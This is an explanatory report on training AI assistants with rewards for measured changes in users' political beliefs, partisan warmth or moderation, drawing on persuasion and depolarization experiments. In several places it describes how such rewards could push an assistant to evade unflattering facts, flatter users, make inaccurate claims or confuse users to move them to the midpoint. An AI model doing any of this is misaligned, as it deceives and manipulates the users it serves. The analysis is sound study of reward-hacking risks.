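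Rewarding an assistant for increasing warmth between partisans might also select for messages that increase support for undemocratic practices. In one treatment, participants read that the media profit from division and that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of it. This reduced animosity by 10.2 points, one of the best results in the study, but increased support for undemocratic practices. Asking people to write about a likable member of the other party reduced animosity by less and increased support for undemocratic practices more than any other treatment did. A developer who looked only at thermometer ratings would have counted both treatments as successes.

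The link was stronger for voting, where treatments that reduced animosity also tended to reduce people's willingness to vote for undemocratic candidates of their own party (correlation 0.56). However, only the four treatments with the largest effects on animosity, each at least 9 points, produced a significant change in this willingness. Among the AI conversations above, only synthetic contact with Democrats warmed feelings toward the other party by that much.

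The few AI experiments that measured attitudes toward democracy are no more encouraging. Kim and colleagues found no effect on support for violence or undemocratic practices. Zhu and colleagues found that people who defended their own view against the chatbot ended up with slightly lower support for democratic norms than people who wrote an essay for the same side. Both teams had trouble detecting improvement because most participants already rejected violence and rule-breaking.

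Results from outside the United States are more hopeful. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes a 2026 experiment in nine democracies. Researchers told a third of the participants that supporters of rival parties have a lot in common and asked them to name at least three similarities. This group became warmer toward their opponents, less willing to discriminate against them and more supportive of democratic principles, except in the United States, where the exercise had no effect. But thinking about what opponents share with you might strengthen your respect for their rights directly, rather than by making you warmer toward them.

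For American users, then, warmer feelings toward the other party don't reliably indicate commitment to democracy. They may still be good for families, friendships and workplaces. In the megastudy, treatments that reduced animosity also tended to make people trust others more in general and feel more comfortable having friends from the other party.

Such benefits depend on the feelings lasting. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), a meta-analysis of 77 treatments from 25 published studies, puts the average effect at 5.4 points and finds that it decays within two weeks. Voelkel and colleagues found more persistence, with six of the ten treatments they followed up still reducing animosity after two weeks, though effects had shrunk to about a third of their original size. Researchers often describe such shifts as reversing a number of years of rising hostility, and in the megastudy 5 points equaled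 about eight years. This comparison overstates the benefit because the change is mostly gone by the end of the month.

An assistant has an advantage over a video in a survey because people come back to it. Lira Luttges and colleagues see this as the strength of synthetic contact, but they did not test repeated conversations. *Why Depolarization is Hard* reports experiments on combining and repeating treatments, and its senior author, Sean Westwood, is pessimistic. In Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), Westwood argues that while politicians and media profit from outrage, individual efforts face "a powerful, unending tide". If he is right, an assistant would have to keep warming its users toward the other party indefinitely, a much larger role in their political lives than a ten-minute experiment suggests.

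### When the hostility has a cause

In 1963 a Black resident of Alabama had good reason to feel cold toward the state's Democratic Party, which governed Alabama and kept most Black citizens from voting. Suppose an assistant had persuaded that person to raise their rating of the party from 5 degrees to 40 on a feeling thermometer. If the assistant were rewarded for increasing warmth, it would have earned a large reward, although the party had not changed. The person might even have been worse off, since anger at a real wrong helps people organize against it.

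Less extreme cases are common. The user in the running example might rate the other party at 20 because its local officials tried to throw out valid ballots, including the user's own. An assistant could raise that rating without saying anything false, by talking mostly about the party's kinder members and changing the subject whenever the ballots came up.

A defender of the target could reply that even justified anger tends to spread too far. Anger at the officials who tried to discard the ballots can extend to the user's neighbor, who votes for the same party but took no part in the attempt. A thermometer question about "the party" mixes feelings about both, and a better one would ask separately about leaders and ordinary supporters. This only partly solves the problem, because some ordinary supporters may have cheered the officials on, and there is also no established correct answer to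 how warmly the user should regard those supporters.

The developer also cannot simply exempt users with a real grievance. Supporters of both parties believe that the other side has wronged them, so the developer would have to judge each complaint before deciding whether to reward a warmer rating of the other side.

### Correcting exaggerated beliefs about opponents

A developer can check part of the reply about the neighbor, because many of the beliefs behind the user's feeling are true or false, even though the feeling itself is not. For example, if the user thinks that most of the other party's supporters approve of throwing out valid ballots, a survey can show whether most of them do.

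The calibration reward from the previous section also applies here. Now b₀ and b₁ are the user's initial and final estimates of the share of opponents who hold some view, and q is the share found by a good survey. Suppose the user thinks 70 percent of opponents would refuse to accept a lost election, and the survey figure is 30 percent. An assistant that lowers the estimate to 40 percent gets a reward of 0.4² − 0.1² = 0.15, while one that lowers it to 5 percent gets only about 0.10. If the survey figure is instead 70 percent, the user was right, and an assistant that lowers the estimate to 40 percent gets −0.09. The reward therefore penalizes an assistant for soothing a user by making accurate beliefs about the other side less accurate.

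This approach also has some of the better evidence on democratic attitudes. In the megastudy's most effective treatment against support for undemocratic practices, participants estimated how many of their opponents favored such practices and then saw the true, much lower figures. Participants' own support fell by 5.8 points. A plausible explanation is that people are more willing to break the rules when they think the other side is about to.

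Its effect on warmth is less certain. Two treatments in the megastudy that showed people how much the parties agree on policy, one of them a simple chatbot, reduced animosity by only 3.3 and 3.4 points. *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization, study finds* (2024) reports a negative result from Westwood and colleagues, who also found that people's estimates of their opponents' support for violence and undemocratic practices varied greatly from one survey to the next. This variation makes the estimates a noisy baseline for a training reward. A control group would correct for it on average, but not for any single user.

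The survey figures also need care, because the share of a party that "supports" breaking a rule depends heavily on how the question describes the rule and can change after an election. The earlier answer key's safeguards, such as dated sources and the exclusion of disputed questions, apply here too. A model's own impression of the parties shouldn't replace the survey figures, since the Republican chatbot in the synthetic contact study differed so much from real Republicans.

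Most of the misperceptions in these studies made opponents look worse than they were, so correcting them should usually make users feel warmer toward the other party. But some users view their opponents too favorably. If a user thinks 10 percent of opponents would refuse to accept a lost election and the survey figure is 30 percent, the calibration reward favors telling the user, even though their rating of the other party may well drop. Adding a bonus for warmth would reward the assistant for withholding the correction in those cases.

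## Moving policy opinions toward the middle, and how the three targets differ

The user in the running example could learn the right arrival figure, warm to the other party and still want exactly the same immigration policy. The third possible target is that policy opinion itself. If x is the user's answer on a seven-point scale, its distance from the midpoint is

$$D = |x - 4|$$

and an assistant rewarded for moderation would earn more the further D fell. This user starts at 2, so D is 2, and it would reach zero if the user came to answer 4. The same goes for someone who starts at 6 and wants more immigration, so the assistant has to push the two users in opposite directions.

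Moving people closer to the midpoint usually moves them closer to each other, but not always. If one voter is at 5 and another at 7, moving the first to 4 lowers their average distance from the midpoint but widens the gap between them from two points to three.

### Steering people to the center

The main evidence on this target comes from two experiments by Walter. In the first, in December 2024, Walter asked 811 Americans what the next administration should do about aid to Ukraine. Answers ran from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes for Ukraine to win), with 4 meaning "keep the current level". Walter excluded everyone who initially chose 4.

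Participants could then talk with GPT-4o for six minutes. Its system prompt told it to argue for option 4 and to make clear that it thought the moderate position was best. If someone at 1 or 7 would not move that far, it was to try to move them one step.

In the treated group, 33 percent of participants moved closer to the center, compared with 9 percent of the control group. Most treated participants, 62 percent, gave the same answer as before. The treated group's average distance from the center changed by 0.39 scale points more than the control group's. The gap between liberals and conservatives narrowed by 15 percent in the treated group, from 1.86 points to 1.58.

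Walter does not show how the headline reduction of about 20 percentage points follows from these figures. It probably means 20 percent of the starting distance from the center. For a group that started 1.9 points away, a typical distance in Walter's second experiment, a move of 0.39 points would be about a fifth of that distance.

The control chatbot was instructed to validate people and avoid any argument that might make them reconsider, so the experiment compares steering with reassurance. The reassurance does not seem to have hardened many opinions, since only 7 percent of the control group moved further from the center and the gap between liberals and conservatives barely grew. But participants who started at 1 or 7 could not move further out, so the scale could not have shown their opinions hardening.

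A bigger problem is that a chatbot that explained both sides might also have moved people toward the center, and the control chatbot was designed to prevent that. An experiment described in Neuroscience News' *Facts Can Heal Divides, Not Just Deepen Them* gives some reason to expect this effect. Eran Amsalem, Michael Stagnaro and colleagues gave Americans a large set of credible facts for and against gun control, with a small payment for learning them. Participants' opinions became more moderate and remained so a month later, and participants did not become more hostile to people who disagreed.

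Walter's second experiment, in August 2025, used the immigration question from the running example. One group talked with GPT-4o, again instructed to bring them to the middle. Another talked with a person from the other side of the issue, who would earn a dollar for moderating their views and was told to hide that goal. A third group read a list of five arguments for each side, the same ones the chatbot and the human persuaders had.

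| Treatment | Change in distance from the center (scale points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---:|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.14 | Yes |
| Human persuader | −0.10 | No |
| Written arguments | −0.24 | Yes |

Walter describes all three as reducing polarization by roughly 10 percentage points, and the differences between them were not significant. But this experiment had no untreated group, so the changes include any that would have happened anyway. The experiment also left out people who first answered 4, which makes some moderation likely by chance. Someone who wavers between 3 and 4 gets into the study only by answering 3 first, and a later answer of 4 looks like moderation. People who would have moved from 4 to 3 were excluded, so their answers can't offset this.

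Still, the written arguments did at least as well as the chatbot, even though everyone read the same text and nobody tailored it to move them toward the middle. Participants enjoyed the chatbot most, but enjoyment did not predict who moderated, while feeling that they had learned something did. If moderation is a by-product of learning the arguments on both sides, a developer can produce it without rewarding the model for it.

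Neither experiment reduced hostility much. In the first, participants said they better understood people with very different opinions but did not feel significantly warmer toward them. In the second, the chatbot raised participants' agreement that such people share their moral values by 2.9 points out of 100, but its effect on warmth was not significant. When participants could share a dollar with someone from the other side, all three groups gave similar amounts.

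The human persuaders' own attitudes changed too. The persuaders ended up 0.12 points closer to the center, but their warmth toward people who disagreed with them fell by 2.9 points, and their reported understanding of those people fell by 6.3 points.

### Where the middle comes from

An earlier version of Walter's paper calls the choice of the center on Ukraine "a debatable design choice" and contrasts it with conspiracy theories, where evidence can show which belief is right. Walter's reasons were that people tend to prefer the status quo and that option 4 was the most popular answer before the screening. These are reasons to expect people to accept the position, but they don't make it correct.

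Because the midpoint is tied to current policy, it also moves when the policy does. If the government halved its aid to Ukraine, someone who still wanted the old amount would have to change their answer from 4 to 5 or 6. An assistant trained to bring people to 4 would immediately have to start arguing for less aid than before, even if nothing about the war had changed. If the government ended its aid, "stop any support" and "keep the current level" would describe the same policy.

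The immigration question has a different problem. It asks whether the country should *reduce* the number of immigrants it admits each year, and someone happy with the current number could reasonably answer 6, "disagree strongly". If the question asked whether the country should *increase* the number, the same person could again answer 6. The first answer would put them on the pro-immigration side and the second on the anti-immigration side, so the reward would push them in opposite directions depending on the wording.

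The midpoint is even harder to interpret when participants rate their agreement with a statement they wrote themselves, as they did in Kim and colleagues' study. A participant who wrote that both parties should compromise on immigration, and completely agreed with that statement, would be as far from the midpoint as possible.

People also choose the middle for reasons other than holding moderate views. According to *Middle alternatives revisited*, survey designers suspect that a midpoint attracts people who have no opinion, or who lean one way but don't want the effort of working out which. An assistant could therefore earn the reward by confusing users or wearing them out.

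The middle position can also be badly wrong. An American survey in 1850 could have offered answers ranging from abolishing slavery at once to allowing it in every state, with "keep the current laws" at the center. An assistant rewarded for moving users toward the middle would have talked abolitionists out of their position.

Because users approach the midpoint from both sides, the assistant also has a reason to tell each side different things. Walter's prompt contained one set of arguments for people who wanted less aid to Ukraine and another for people who wanted more. The first set included the claim that the United States was not paying much, about 0.35 percent of its 2021 GDP, and the second included the claim that it was paying a lot, about $175 billion. Walter had the arguments fact-checked, and both figures may well be fair. But the most useful reply to someone wondering about the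 cost would give both, whichever side they were on.

### The case for moderation

Defenders of this target can argue that democracies need compromise. *How the manner in which data is visualized affects and corrects (mis)perceptions* cites research that links polarization to less effective legislatures and less support for compromises that would benefit both sides. On this view, an assistant would only have to bring voters close enough together for their representatives to agree on a level of immigration, without knowing which level is right.

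This is a reasonable hope, but people can compromise without changing their minds about what would be best. The user in the running example might still answer 2 but accept a bill that keeps immigration at its current level in exchange for stricter enforcement. Someone else might move to 4 and then refuse to accept anything else. Walter's second experiment measured people's willingness to compromise, and none of the three treatments changed it detectably. A developer who cares about compromise would do better to measure it directly than to infer it from how close users' opinions are to the midpoint.

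### Do ordinary assistants already moderate opinion?

Some writers argued in 2026 that assistants already have a moderating effect without any such target. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, credits the idea to the *Financial Times* journalist John Burn-Murdoch and the writers Dylan Matthews and Dan Williams. Kotran argues that social media feeds reward engagement, while chatbots answer questions, and that developers need chatbots to be accurate because their most important customers are businesses. Kotran therefore expects people who switch from feeds to chatbots to see better sources and less from the political fringe.

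Burn-Murdoch's evidence came from a simulation, which James Rosen-Birch criticizes in UnHerd (2026). By Rosen-Birch's account, language models played the users and discussed politics with mainstream assistants. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's new opinion as

$$x_1 = 0.8\,x_0 + 0.2\,m$$

where x₀ is the user's original opinion and m is the assistant's. With this formula, any user who starts out more extreme than the assistant on the same side must become more moderate. The simulation can show where assistants stand on political questions, but it assumes that users move toward them. Rosen-Birch objects that Burn-Murdoch justified the 20 percent with a study of models instructed to persuade, and that ordinary assistants tend to tell users what they want to hear.

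There is better evidence that assistants inform people. The UK AI Security Institute found that about one in eight British voters used chatbots to get answers around an election, and that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine. But voters who know more are not necessarily more moderate.

Williams's claim is also slightly different. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes Williams as saying that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion". Experts are not always in the middle. They are close to one end of the scale on whether common vaccines are safe, for example, so an assistant that brought users closer to expert opinion would move an undecided user away from the midpoint.

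A randomized experiment could test whether an ordinary assistant, given no instructions to persuade or reassure, moderates users' opinions. If it does, a developer gains little by also rewarding it for moving users toward the midpoint. That reward would mainly make a difference where good information leads people somewhere other than the midpoint.

### Comparing truth, hostility and the midpoint

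| | More accurate beliefs | Less hostility | Opinions nearer the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an outside standard? | Yes, where evidence can settle the question | Not for the feeling, though surveys can check beliefs about opponents | No, the wording of the question and current policy determine the midpoint |
| Must the user's policy opinion change? | No | No, though it sometimes does | Yes |
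| Does the effect last? | Often for weeks or months, sometimes weakened | Mostly gone within a month | Still present after a month on Ukraine |
| Can success harm another target? | Yes, an unflattering fact can raise hostility | Yes, the assistant can hide such a fact | Yes, the human persuaders moderated but became colder toward opponents |

The differences in how long effects last are only suggestive. The midpoint target is the hardest of the three to defend because it requires changing the user's opinion, and a developer's only justification for moving a user from 2 to 4 is that 4 is closer to the middle of the scale.

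Accuracy about political opponents and warmth toward them often improve together. *Dynamics of sociopolitical polarization and effects of misperception-correcting information* reports that during Brazil's 2022 elections, researchers told supporters of Lula and of Bolsonaro what share of each side favored legalizing early abortion, which was a minority of both. Lula's supporters then rated their opponents 6.6 points more likable, and Bolsonaro's supporters rated theirs 5.4 points more likable. *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* says that accurate information about opponents generally lowers hostility toward them.

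But beliefs can also improve while feelings stay much the same. *Can Knowing the Truth Bring Us Closer Together* (Frawley-Panyard, 2026) describes a University of Michigan study in which Democrats and Republicans each thought their own party was about 20 percent more competent and trustworthy than the other. Tests showed no meaningful difference. Learning this shrank the perceived gap by more than 60 percent, yet participants remained much warmer toward their own party. Their behavior changed somewhat more than their feelings did. They had wanted about a dollar extra to chat with someone from the other party, and that amount fell by roughly 30 percent.

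The targets conflict when the truth about the other party is unflattering. Suppose the user in the running example wants Congress to pay for more immigration judges and asks how the other party voted on a bill to fund them. The user thinks there is a 50 percent chance that most of its senators voted for the bill. A truthful assistant says that nearly all of them voted against it, according to the public record, and explains the senators' reasons. The user now puts the chance at 10 percent, rates the other party at 12 degrees instead of 20, and still answers 2 on immigration.

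In this invented example, the calibration reward is 0.5² − 0.1² = 0.24, the warmth reward is −8 degrees and the midpoint reward is zero. A second assistant avoids the question about the vote and talks about how many of the other party's supporters volunteer in their communities. The user learns nothing about the bill but warms by 10 degrees.

If the developer adds the two rewards together, counting 100 degrees of warmth as 1, the truthful assistant wins by 0.16 to 0.10. If the developer doubles the weight on warmth, the evasive assistant wins by 0.20 to 0.08.

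It is unclear how often true facts have this effect. In the ten-country experiment on policy disputes, according to Poliscidata, participants who brought up immigration when asked about cultural issues were more distrustful of the other side than those who did not, mainly on the political right. But *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization, study finds* reports that people who saw false, unflattering statistics about the other party believed them without becoming more hostile. The drop of 8 degrees may therefore be unusually large. Even if the user's rating didn't fall at all, the evasive assistant would still score higher once the weight on warmth was above 2.4, because it would gain 10 degrees by avoiding the question.

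## How a measured attitude shift is turned into a reward

The two assistants in the Senate vote example were easy to score because the example included the user's answers before and after each conversation. Training requires scores for a huge number of replies, and no user will ever read most of them. To get these scores, a developer would collect conversations along with users' survey answers from before and after each one, train a reward model to predict how the answers change, and use its predictions to choose or reinforce replies.

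### Labels, predictions and selection

Each conversation first needs a label, a number for how far the user moved in the desired direction. Suppose a user starts 80 percent sure of a claim about immigration that the evidence makes 2 percent likely. The user rates their own party 60 degrees above the other and answers 2 on the seven-point scale. After the conversation, the user is 60 percent sure, the gap is 50 degrees and the answer is 3. The label is 0.27 if the target is accuracy, 10 if it is lower hostility and 1 if it is moderation. The transcript is the same in all three cases, so a developer could switch targets just by changing the labels.

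Inserting these labels into the training objective from the first section gives one objective for each target:

$$J_{\text{accuracy}} = E[\,(b_0 - q)^2 - (b_1 - q)^2\,] - \beta D$$

$$J_{\text{hostility}} = E[\,A_0 - A_1\,] - \beta D$$

$$J_{\text{midpoint}} = E[\,|x_0 - 4| - |x_1 - 4|\,] - \beta D$$

J is the quantity that training increases. As before, b is the user's confidence in a claim, q is the confidence the evidence supports, A is affective polarization and x is the answer on the seven-point scale. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the surveys before and after the conversation. D is the penalty for diverging from the starting model, and β is its weight. The labels have different units, so a β that restrains the accuracy objective would barely restrain the hostility objective unless the developer rescaled β.

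None of these formulas subtracts a control group's change, and they don't need to for choosing between replies. The change a user would have undergone anyway is the same for every reply the assistant might give at that moment, so subtracting it would not affect how the replies rank. The developer still needs a control group to find out whether the assistant has any effect.

The second step is the reward model. If h is the conversation so far, y the next reply and s the label, the simplest method is to fit a model r̂ that minimizes the average squared error of its predictions:

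$$\min_{\hat r}\; E[\,(\hat r(h,y) - s)^2\,]$$

In training, the prediction r̂(h, y) then replaces the label. The developer needs this step because one person's attitude change is weak evidence about the effect of one reply. In the synthetic contact experiment, thermometer ratings had a standard deviation of about 21 degrees. With that much spread, a simple experiment comparing two replies whose true effects differ by 1 degree would need nearly 7,000 people per reply to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A reward model avoids the need for so many people per reply by pooling data from thousands of different conversations.

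Reinforcement learning and best-of-k selection are two ways to use the predictions. In best-of-k selection, the assistant writes k candidate replies and sends the one with the highest predicted score, and its parameters don't change. Selection is milder because it can only pick a reply the assistant would have written within k attempts. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 candidates is on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is only 1.9 above it. In reinforcement learning, only the penalty D limits how far the scores can rise.

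### A reward model for persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues carried out these steps for persuasion in a study published in *Science* in December 2025. To find out how persuasive AI could become, they instructed their models to win British adults over to an assigned stance on one of 707 political issues. A developer could build a reward model for any of the three civic targets in the same way, although theirs did nothing to reduce polarization.

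Before and after the conversation, participants used 0–100 scales to say how far they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers cut each of 56,283 conversations into fragments consisting of the first turn, the first two turns, and so on. They then trained a version of GPT-4o to predict from each fragment how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They labelled every fragment with the result of the whole conversation, so a poor reply in the middle of a successful conversation gets some undeserved credit. This should matter less as the number of conversations grows.

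The researchers also trained the reward model to predict whether the participant would give the latest message a thumbs-up, what the participant would write next, and how they would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, strength of argument and empathy. They added these tasks to keep the model from memorizing its training data, and evaluated it only on how well it predicted persuasion.

In the later experiments, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies at each turn (20 in the final study), and the participant saw the one the reward model scored highest. This added 2.32 percentage points to an average persuasive effect of 7.3 across two open models, the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o,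 a far larger and more expensive model.

The gain for commercial models was only 0.63 points on top of 9.8, and the first of the two studies that tested them found no gain. The researchers suspect that commercial models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less to choose from. If so, the gain from selection understates what reinforcement learning could do to these models, since it can train them to write replies that they would rarely write on their own.

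The researchers also tried fine-tuning the open models on 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations. This added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. Participants whose attitudes shifted unusually far probably did so partly for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, so many of these conversations may have seemed persuasive by chance. A reward model that also learns from the failures has a better chance of distinguishing persuasion from luck.

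Personalization helped very little. Giving information about the participant to the persuading model, the reward model, or both added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. This information included the participant's initial opinion, their reasons for it and, in the later studies, their age, education, party and trust in AI. A developer with a civic target might therefore lose little by leaving users' political profiles out of training. The midpoint target is an exception, because the assistant has to know which side of the midpoint the user is on.

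### More facts, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight prompts. The most persuasive, an instruction to focus on facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values were less persuasive. Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

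The reward model also favored replies with more claims, which added 1.15 claims per conversation for the open models. At 0.30 points per claim, that would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. This estimate is rough because the 0.30 comes from comparing prompts, but it suggests that the reward model was mostly responding to something other than the number of claims.

The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. These ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. By this standard, 81 percent of claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

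| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reward model chooses replies, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Llama 405B told to invent facts, compared with being told to use facts | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

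The prompt to concentrate on facts caused one of the largest drops in accuracy. With it, 62 percent of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved opinion by 15.9 points, and 30 percent of their claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent across all conversations.

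The evidence suggests that false claims don't persuade better than true ones. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, as the last row of the table shows, and none of the studies found that inaccurate claims went with more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where several of the researchers work, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model packing its replies with facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material.

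That is somewhat reassuring about the models' tactics, but a reward for attitude change is the same whether the claims behind the change are true or false, so it doesn't discourage false claims that come along with the extra facts. The accuracy target has the same problem. The calibration reward depends on the user's belief about the arrival figure, and an assistant could correct that belief by citing a report that does not exist. A developer would have to check the assistant's claims separately and reduce the reward for each false one.

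### Why real users supply so little data

All of this data came from paid participants, who could collect their fee after two turns of conversation. Ordinary users, who might open an assistant to fix a spreadsheet, have little reason to fill in a feeling thermometer before and after a conversation. Those who agreed would probably be unusually interested in politics, and a reward model trained on their answers might be inaccurate for everyone else.

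Users who leave before the second survey also complicate the measurement, because they may be the ones who disliked the conversation. In the first test on commercial models by Hackenburg and colleagues, 4.1 percent of participants who saw replies chosen by the reward model left before giving their final opinion, compared with 2.8 percent of those who saw ordinary replies. The gap was smaller in the next study and not statistically significant. The main results held when the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their original opinion. Unpaid users can close the window whenever they like, so far more of them would leave, and the results would depend much more on such an assumption.

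Everyday conversations also have much smaller effects. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* found that covert persuasion shifted answers to a yes-or-no policy question by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single open attempt. Based on the effects in standard deviations, a simple experiment would need about 120 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the larger effect, and about 13,600 for the smaller one. A developer training on ordinary use would be trying to measure how much individual replies contribute to an effect this small.

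The reward is also delayed. An answer to a math problem can be scored immediately, but a user's final opinion can be measured only after the conversation, and a lasting change only weeks later. In the persuasion study, more than half of the immediate effect was gone after a month, and the replies with the largest immediate effects may not have the largest lasting ones. The developer could wait a month for every label, but many users would not respond to a second survey, and by then the assistant they had talked to might be out of date. As a compromise, the developer could follow up with a small paid sample and use the results to train a second model to predict which immediate changes last.

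### Simulated users

A language model playing the user is inexpensive, answers every survey and can report its opinion after every message. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) cites scale and a smaller need for human data as reasons to use such simulators, but warns that they can be biased, drift from their assigned behavior and react strongly to small changes in the prompt. Researchers already train persuaders with simulated listeners. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), the reward at each turn is the change in the simulated listener's belief.

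Such a reward measures one model's prediction of how a person would respond. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested how accurate such predictions are. They asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each topic. Six language models then simulated each participant, using the same comments and a description of that person's background and personality.

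When the models also had the participant's real starting opinion, five of the six showed no overall bias toward either side. Their errors for individuals were still considerable, averaging 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. When they had to predict the starting opinion as well, all six failed. Newer and more capable models did not always do better.

Three of the differences between the models and the people would affect a civic reward. The simulated participants changed position more often than real ones, but by smaller amounts, and they ended up neutral too often. They were also poor at predicting which comments people would find convincing.

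The pull toward neutral would make an assistant with a midpoint target look more successful than it was. But if the pull were the same for every reply, it would not affect which reply won. Misjudging what people find convincing is more harmful because it can change which reply wins, and the reward is meant to choose between replies.

Simulated users can also object at unrealistic rates. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) took real conversations in which an assistant had challenged or endorsed a user's belief, and compared the user's actual next message with one written by a simulator. Real users pushed back after 20.5 percent of challenges and 8.2 percent of endorsements. The main simulator, a GPT-6 model, pushed back 27.1 percent of the time in both cases.

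That simulator's objections depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, it objected 49 percent of the time when another model judged the assistant's position incorrect and 21 percent of the time when the other model judged it correct. Real users objected 24 and 19 percent of the time. An assistant trained against this simulator would have many of its errors caught in training, but could then be deployed to users who miss most of them. Two simulators based on Claude models reacted to disagreement more like real users, but they objected far too often. A developer would therefore have to test each simulator against real people before relying on it.

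Another option is to train the simulator to respond as psychological theory predicts. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), a model playing the listener earns

$$r = 1 - |\mu - \mu^{*}|$$

where μ is the probability it ends up assigning to a claim and μ* is the probability that a mathematical model of human belief predicts. Some of these mathematical models assume ideal reasoning and others assume that people believe what suits them. A high reward means that the simulated listener follows the chosen theory, and developers would still need real people to find out whether the theory is right about immigration or the opposing party.

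### Engagement signals

Assistants already produce other data about their users that is easy to collect and mostly arrives quickly, but none of it measures a belief, a feeling about the other party or a policy opinion. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked a reply. A long conversation shows interest, or perhaps that the first few answers didn't help. A return visit shows that the assistant was useful or pleasant enough to use again.

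Satisfaction and engagement signals may even work against civic aims. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people gave higher satisfaction ratings to partisan agreement, and Huang found that real users were slightly more likely to leave after a challenge than after an endorsement. A reward for keeping people talking would therefore tend to favor agreeing with them. Before substituting any engagement signal for measured attitude change, a developer could survey a few thousand consenting users and check whether the signal predicts that change at all.

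### Does any developer do this?

A December 2026 search of the web, research papers and news found no developer that trains an assistant on measured changes in civic attitudes. Companies keep much of their training private, so one could be doing this without announcing it.

The closest product that turned up was DepolarizingGPT, a political chatbot described in The Fulcrum's *unbiased artificial intelligence*. It gives three answers to every prompt: one from the left, one from the right and one that tries to integrate the two. It is defined by this format, which its makers chose because they expect it to reduce polarization, rather than by any measured change in its users.

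Some researchers train models with polarization or political balance in mind, but they score text. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) uses the usual sequence of fine-tuning, reward modeling and reinforcement learning to adjust how engaging and polarizing news content is. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), a judge model rates each reply from 1 (left-leaning) to 5 (right-leaning), and the reward is highest at 3. Unhelpful replies get no reward even if they are balanced, so the model can't get the reward by avoiding the question. Both rewards can be computed as soon as the text is written, without asking users what they think.

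## What goes wrong when measured depolarization is rewarded

A developer who rewards an assistant for narrowing the gap between two thermometer ratings rewards every way of narrowing it, including ways that help nobody. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

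El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when pushing a measure too far is useless for the real goal, and strong when it harms the goal. They prove that the difference depends on how the mismatch between measure and goal is distributed, and that optimizing the measure can be counterproductive if very large mismatches are not too rare. For a depolarization score, a very large mismatch would be a conversation that closes the gap completely but leaves the user a worse citizen.

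### Four ways a measure and a goal come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant call the most basic kind of failure regressional. A measure is the goal plus some error, so the option that scores highest probably owes part of its score to error. Suppose the true effects of an assistant's candidate replies on a user's warmth have a standard deviation of 1 degree, and a reward model's errors in predicting them have a standard deviation of 2. The highest-scoring of 12 replies will have a predicted effect about 3.6 degrees above average, but a true effect only about 0.7 degrees above average. Any imperfect measure has this problem, though it mostly makes gains smaller than predicted rather than causing harm.

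Extremal failures happen when optimization pushes a measure into a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary partisans, a smaller gap probably goes with greater willingness to work with the other side. But a gap of zero may mean that someone has stopped caring about either party, and a reward model trained on ordinary conversations would have few examples of such people.

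A causal failure occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated only because a third factor affects both, so raising the measure does not change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to favor length, and selecting for high reward then produces longer answers that are no better. Partisan warmth and respect for democratic rules may be related in this way. If people who trust others have more of both, an assistant that raises only warmth will not increase respect for the rules. That would fit the experiments by Broockman and colleagues, which changed feelings a great deal but political outcomes hardly at all.

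Adversarial failures happen when someone else with a stake in the measure manipulates it. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. A political campaign could tell its supporters to report colder feelings after any conversation that mentioned its candidate's record, which would train the assistant to avoid the subject.

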